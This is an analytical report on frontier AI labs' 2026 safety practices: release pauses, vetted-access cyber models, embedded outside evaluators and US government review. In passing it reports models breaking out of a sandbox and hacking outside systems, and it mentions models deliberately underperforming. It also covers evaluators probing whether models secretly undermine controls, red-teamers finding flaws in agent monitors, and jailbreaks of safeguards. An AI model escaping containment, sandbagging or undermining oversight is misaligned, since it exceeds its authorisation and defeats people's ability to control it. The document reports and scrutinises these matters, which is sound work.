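Anthropic's other changes are better evidence that it is making sacrifices. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei suggests the wait should eventually be perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

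Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though they should have fallen if investors thought that every delay destroyed value. But one morning's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay, because Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and rumours were circulating that it had made a breakthrough in codebreaking. The rise also makes the announcement slightly less impressive as a sacrifice, since a chief executive who expects approval for slowing down needs less courage to do it.

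### How competition changed the promises

Both companies used to promise more firmly that they would hold dangerous models back. OpenAI had said that it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In April 2025 it revised its framework to allow the release of a model rated High if there are sufficient safeguards. The revision also added the clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements after a less careful rival releases a model.

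OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents this as a narrow exception. Before using it, the company would "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". A sensible argument for such a clause is that a company protects fewer people by withholding its model if criminals can already get the same dangerous capability from another company.

Under such a clause, the least careful developer can loosen the rules for everyone else. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it as a sign that nothing the company says about AI safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, saw a race to the bottom speeding up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models, but was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

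Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Anthropic itself argued that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe, which is also an argument about competition.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, illustrated this argument with numbers. Suppose a company believes there is about an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, but only a 60% chance if somebody else in the race does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, even though the company thinks continuing carries a one-in-five risk of disaster. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals. If every leading developer believes this about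 itself, each has a reason to continue, and most of them must be wrong.

The money involved makes that belief convenient. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in over $11.5 billion in the same quarter. 刘 relays that some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed and wanted it to catch up. OpenAI announced its August pauses just as these reports came out, which counts in its favour.

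That same week, the two companies publicly disagreed about whether to slow down. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced it was pausing some of its work. Axios called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period.

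Later events cast doubt on Anthropic's confidence. In October METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and in November Anthropic announced delays of its own. OpenAI had its own reasons for caution in August, because its models had done more harm. Both companies' models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but OpenAI's had broken out of a sandbox, while Anthropic's had accidentally been given internet access by staff.

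In 2026 both companies paused more than ever before, even though their written promises to pause had weakened. Their executives chose most of these pauses case by case. This approach lets them respond to problems that no framework anticipated, such as the misalignment in OpenAI's unreleased models, but they can also decline to pause next time without breaking any promise.

### Does good practice spread?

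Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or public approval. He says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

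There is some evidence that safety commitments spread from one company to another. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman made a similar public commitment for OpenAI that month. Weaker promises can spread too. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in 2025, and less than a year later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. The timing doesn't prove that either company copied the other in either case.

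Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and Nolan reports that some of them accuse it of pushing the whole industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Amodei's strategy works best for the company in the lead. He concedes that being in the lead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. He can't show that it does, because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

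Both chief executives now want rules that would also apply to their rivals. Amodei has called for legislation that includes binding tests. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, and suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model has reached a limit. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and what a company would have to do to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

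## Releasing a model only to approved users

Until rules bind every developer, a company that doubts a model is safe for the public can still sell it to customers it has vetted. A developer can restrict a release by giving only approved users access to the model, or by letting everyone use it and loosening the safeguards only for approved users.

Most restricted releases so far concern cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. To know whether a flaw in its software matters, a company has to find out whether somebody could exploit it. Anthropic also vets life scientists, whose work its biology safeguards often block.

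### How a user gets approved

The most detailed public rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded on 6 October 2026. Applicants choose one of three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
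| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals applying to Anthropic for access show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe the work they want to do, and those seeking the higher tiers have to prove they already do it. A testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs, among other things, a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a redacted sample of recent work. Anthropic wants evidence it can check for itself, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

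Approved users in every tier accept terms that forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. By default they may use the program only for their own organisation's security work and for independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval, and its clients can't yet prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic stores approved users' prompts and the model's answers to look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer console loses access to the program in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

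OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of the company's equivalent programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the external filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. In August, OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, because it still had the refusals it learned in training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. Blue approval therefore made almost no difference for the riskiest work, though it still helped people find flaws, analyse malware and check patches.

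Vetting users does not stop a model from taking actions they didn't authorize. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber while it was still investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part in the breach, but OpenAI acknowledged that looser safeguards increase the risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It urged customers to turn on an automatic reviewer that can block an agent's destructive actions.

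### Four restricted releases in 2026

| Model | First users | Grounds for the restriction | How access changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Too good at finding and exploiting flaws for the safeguards of the time | About 150 more organisations from 2 June; never public |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Organisations already using Mythos Preview | The public version, Fable 5, blocks risky cyber work | Available through a scanning product from 21 August; open applications for its successor from 6 October |
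| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | A small group of cyber defenders | Google wanted to be sure the model was robust | Public on 13 October |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Critical cyber ability, with safeguards loosened for security work | OpenAI promised to extend it to all Daybreak Red customers |

Mythos Preview was the strictest case. Anthropic shared the model through a programme whose announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. When it added a second group in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report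 that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. It may have given up on precision, which would make the release easier to reconcile with its earlier statement, since Fable 5's safeguards were strong but blocked a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic gave its existing partners Mythos 5 for that work.

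In August, after the interruption caused by the export controls, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 by letting business customers use it to scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested patches, but could not prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious customer cannot steer the model towards an attack. The argument is weaker if customers can scan somebody else's code, since a list of its flaws would help an attacker.

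By October, an individual bug hunter with a paid subscription could apply to use Mythos 5.1 directly. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens, down from $25 for Mythos Preview. Access had widened over seven months, but every direct user still needed approval.

Google's restriction was far shorter. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold Argon from the public for now. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reported that paid developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but that Google gave no date for a general launch. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers 13 days after the restricted release. Defenders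 can't have fixed much in that time, so the delay makes more sense as a final trial of the model. This fits Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which said access would widen once Google was satisfied with the model's robustness.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, only to approved defenders. Astra itself had already been on general release for two months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

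Daybreak has grown quickly. In June, about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. By August, both individuals and organisations could apply for either tier. In September, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity in the United States for Blue, and it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure.

### Does a head start help defenders?

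Anthropic and OpenAI both justify restricted release by saying that it gives defenders time. They expect attackers to eventually get models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, whatever any one company does. Defenders who get such models first can fix flaws before attackers have equal tools. Starting with the most widely used software should protect the most people, because one fix to an operating system protects everyone who installs it.

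The models have found flaws that people missed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Within two months, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

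Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Somebody has to confirm that each one is real, tell the software's maintainers, write a patch and get users to install it. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Fixing 10,000 flaws in that time would mean fixing roughly 830 to 1,670 a month, even if nobody found any more. Mozilla employs people to do this, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that other software depends on.

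Six months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This counts against the head-start argument but doesn't refute it, since defenders might have been worse off without the programme. It also suggests that early access to a model helps an organisation much less if it can't act on what the model finds. Anthropic now sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure and scans open-source projects for free, which addresses the shortage more directly than giving more people access to the model.

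### Objections to choosing the users

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so their smaller competitors had reason to complain. Anthropic can justify starting with Microsoft or the Linux Foundation by how many people use their software, but that argument is weaker for a security vendor whose rivals also protect customers.

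Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By early June it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand of those. Open applications and funding have since weakened the objection. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Large companies probably still have an advantage in the higher tiers, where applicants must document their security work, run background checks and use computers that the organisation controls.

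Vetting is more transparent than it was in April, when Anthropic chose its own partners and only open-source maintainers could apply publicly. Applicants can now see most of what Anthropic asks for, but meeting the listed criteria doesn't guarantee approval. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but the published rules don't include an appeal to anyone outside the company. The top tier's criteria are the least clear, because Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and hasn't explained what officials look for. The government also knew who the first GPT-5.6 customers were. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be ideal for running large security projects of this kind in the medium term. Such a body could also take over the vetting, which would be fairer to companies that compete with Anthropic's partners.

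A criminal who steals an approved account doesn't have to pass the vetting. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password useless by itself. Anthropic's two higher tiers require logins that resist phishing, in which attackers trick users into giving up their credentials. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, won't require them until 15 December. Until then it also accepts access keys that last up to seven days, so a thief who copies one could use it for up to a week. Defense Access also has no default limit on the number of users, although it allows less dangerous work than the other tiers. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and an honest company may still be wrong about how well its controls work.

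Restricting a model achieves less once attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. In June, within weeks of Mythos 5's launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat it on a test of finding vulnerabilities, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. This did little to end defenders' head start over attackers, because OpenAI also restricted its model. A public model of similar ability with weak safeguards would have done much more to end it.

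Anthropic's own public models are a bigger challenge to the argument. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards on a benchmark of long attack exercises, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5, while Mythos 5.1 requires approval. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models' safeguards block most cyber work for ordinary customers. But by October Anthropic was relying on those safeguards, rather than on a separate restricted model, to keep its strongest cyber skills from the public, and a good enough jailbreak could give attackers the same tools as approved defenders.

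### Why published weights rule out approval

None of these controls works once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the developer later learns of an attack, it can't cut off the attacker's access. The most it can do for vetted defenders is let them use the model for a few months before publication.

Open weights solve some of the problems with vetting. A small security team can use the model without asking permission, and a company can examine its secret code without sending that code to a supplier. OpenAI argued in 2025 that its open-weight models gave developers "the freedom to innovate on their own terms", but attackers can also use such models without permission.

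The defenders' head start therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models are behind. The best ones come from Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so with a gap of that size, an equally capable Chinese model would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough, because Amodei was estimating the overall gap, the gap in cyber skills may be different, and a developer might not publish its strongest model. If one does publish such a model in that period, defenders will have had at most about a year to fix what Mythos Preview could find.

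## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Developers run most of the tests that determine how widely they release a model, and they make more money if the model passes. Even an honest team under pressure to launch may stop looking for problems a little early or accept a generous reading of an unclear result.

A pass on a developer's own lenient test is weaker evidence of safety than a pass on an outsider's stricter one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten new models is too dangerous to release and that both tests pass 95% of the safe ones. If the developer's test also passes 60% of the dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 6.6%. If the outsider's test passes 20% of them, a pass lowers it to about 2.3%. A developer's report that its own model may be dangerous is easier to believe than a pass. When OpenAI announced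 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, there was little reason to suspect the company of exaggerating, because the finding obliged it to slow down.

### What makes an outside test useful

Outside testers need enough time. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, which may be enough to run prepared tests but leaves little time to follow up a strange result. Even a longer test just before launch would miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Such a test also reveals little about the company's monitoring or how it responds when a model misbehaves.

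Testers need access as much as time, because a tester who sees only the finished product can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to show it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave cyber and biology testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal deliberate underperformance.

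Outside evaluators don't have the resources to repeat every experiment. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outside evaluators to review the method rather than repeat the experiment. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their recommendations and publicly explained why it had rejected some of them.

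Testers also need to be free to publish what they find. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required testers to get its written approval before publishing research, and treated anything they produced using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers published reports, but unfavorable findings still needed the company's approval.

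Developers have good reasons to limit what testers see and publish. One is that every outside team with deep access adds some security risk, because a tester that holds keys to unreleased models is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

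Finally, somebody has to act on a bad result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The US government began testing frontier models under President Biden. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute formed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They ran separate tests of the model's biological, cyber and software skills and of its safeguards. Four weeks after the release, they published their methods and results in detail (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), so outsiders could check how they had reached their conclusions.

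The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, and related research. The government had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the president's AI action plan and the commerce secretary's directives. CAISI could therefore test models from five leading developers, but not from Meta.

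CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers early in Trump's second term expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Collin Burns, who used to work at Anthropic, left the job of CAISI director within four days, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall then became director.

According to Axios, the May agreements provide for testing and research but do not give CAISI the power to approve or delay a release. They let the government examine a model while its developer can still change the launch. Officials who want to act on what they learn must use powers held outside CAISI, including the export controls run by other parts of the Commerce Department.

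### Britain's AISI and the September launches

UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, some of which it reportedly lost in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

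A senior US official justified the request by telling Politico that "they're American companies", and said the government followed the same policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when he published his article. By his count, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The White House asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay still prevents a pre-release test if the launch goes ahead on schedule. Customers were already using the models when Politico published its report two days after the launches. The official's claim about a standing policy is harder to assess, because UK AISI had tested Astra before its release less than three weeks earlier. The policy could still have been in place then if American testers had finished with Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release.

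The government does not seem to have objected to outside testing in general, since METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day. If the Politico report is right, METR, a private organisation in the United States, had access to the model before an allied government did.

Britain's absence could matter because UK AISI has found problems that others missed, including in Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Two teams with different methods are more likely to find a flaw than one, even if American officials are just as skilled.

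### Moving evaluators into the companies

After Amodei and Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work on their premises. These embedded evaluators can study a model while the company is still training it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they should also be able to follow the decisions behind a model, speak directly to employees, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

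| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Overall risk, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six staff; Anthropic can redact some information but can't veto conclusions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
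| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment; publishes only on released models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

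Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

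OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can use a handful of OpenAI's models, read their raw chains of thought, and examine selected tests, transcripts and safety cases. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

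Critics focused on the evaluators' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That makes it hard for a worried employee to tip off an evaluator in confidence at a company that had just dismissed three members of its safety staff.

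OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four evaluators good choices and is glad the programme exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it. But he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling a separate pledge, the White House accord on superintelligence, in which AI companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

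### What they can publish, and how they settle disputes

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's earlier terms allowed it to veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no such veto over the conclusions of METR's embedded team. Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR may tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether the findings depend on the missing material.

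METR soon had to use that right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a fair concern in a report on how a company speeds up its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

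Apollo Research must let OpenAI redact confidential information, even when that information supports a conclusion, but OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Conversations with staff can still help Apollo work out where to look. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

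Transluce faces a tighter restriction, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models still in development or testing, so the results withheld under this rule may be the ones the public most needs. Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

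The same committee hears disputes. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at the company, and can then take it to OpenAI's executives and the committee. It can also go directly to the committee. An evaluator can therefore bypass an unhelpful manager, but everyone who can rule on a complaint belongs either to OpenAI or to the foundation behind it.

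*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles from OpenAI that would give developers time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. It makes less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules, because the company can't patch that and nobody can exploit it.

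### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess and to own no shares in it. Its arrangement with Accenture fits that standard poorly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when customers trust the technology.

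OpenAI has offered to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. A firm that hopes for another contract may still prefer not to embarrass its client. Transluce avoids this problem by taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff in advance and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

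Goodfire's position is the most awkward. The company studies what happens inside models, a field called interpretability, and its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a client that might buy the company is still difficult to criticise. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much evidence of how safe they are.

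### What outsiders have found so far

METR's short exercises inside companies have produced some of the clearest results. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found several new weaknesses in three weeks.

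Outside evaluators have also changed how Anthropic justifies its conclusions about risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR then published an updated review, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report.

METR returned to the subject in November with much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met. It based this on expected future models, so METR's finding may not have influenced the decision.

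The review appeared almost four months after the date it covers, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. Deep assessments usually take longer than the few days available for testing before a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* deals with this by assessing companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing. This is a better way to catch dangers that arise inside a company, but someone else must still decide whether a particular model should be launched.

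OpenAI's programme has barely started. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin in early December, and a fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

### Can an outside tester stop a release?

Outside testers can currently only advise developers. For example, UK AISI told Anthropic about its progress towards a universal jailbreak before Claude Fable 5 was launched. The decision was Anthropic's, and it released the model anyway. The company may have been right that the remaining risk was small.

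The best counterexample is the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5, which led to the export controls and took a frontier model off the market. But the researchers had no authority over Anthropic, and their finding was arguably less serious than UK AISI's, since weaker models could find the same flaws. It had a much greater effect because it reached a government willing to act on it.

An alarming enough report from Transluce could also delay an OpenAI launch without government involvement, because the committee that will receive the unredacted findings can delay the company's launches.

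The legislation Amodei has called for would also require auditing and embedded evaluators. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested Congress could empower CAISI to determine when a developer should pause. CAISI could then stop a company based on CAISI's own tests, instead of giving the results to officials who might not use them.

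## How the US government came to review releases

The Trump administration, whose officials receive CAISI's findings, at first opposed this kind of oversight. On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era rule that required AI companies to submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Federal officials grew worried in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models showed how well AI could attack software.

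In May, Trump postponed a White House ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could reduce the country's technological lead, but he signed an order less than two weeks later, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The signed order allows the government 30 days with a model. The May draft would have allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

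### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

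The order covers a model based only on its cyber ability. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its users, unless the model was also good at hacking.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that, under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. Many news reports described them instead as a review before public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and officials used the full period, the partners could get it on 31 March and the public would have to wait longer. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

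The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because the order explicitly preserves powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers against Anthropic.

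### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the company had still tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch on 9 June and received its approval.

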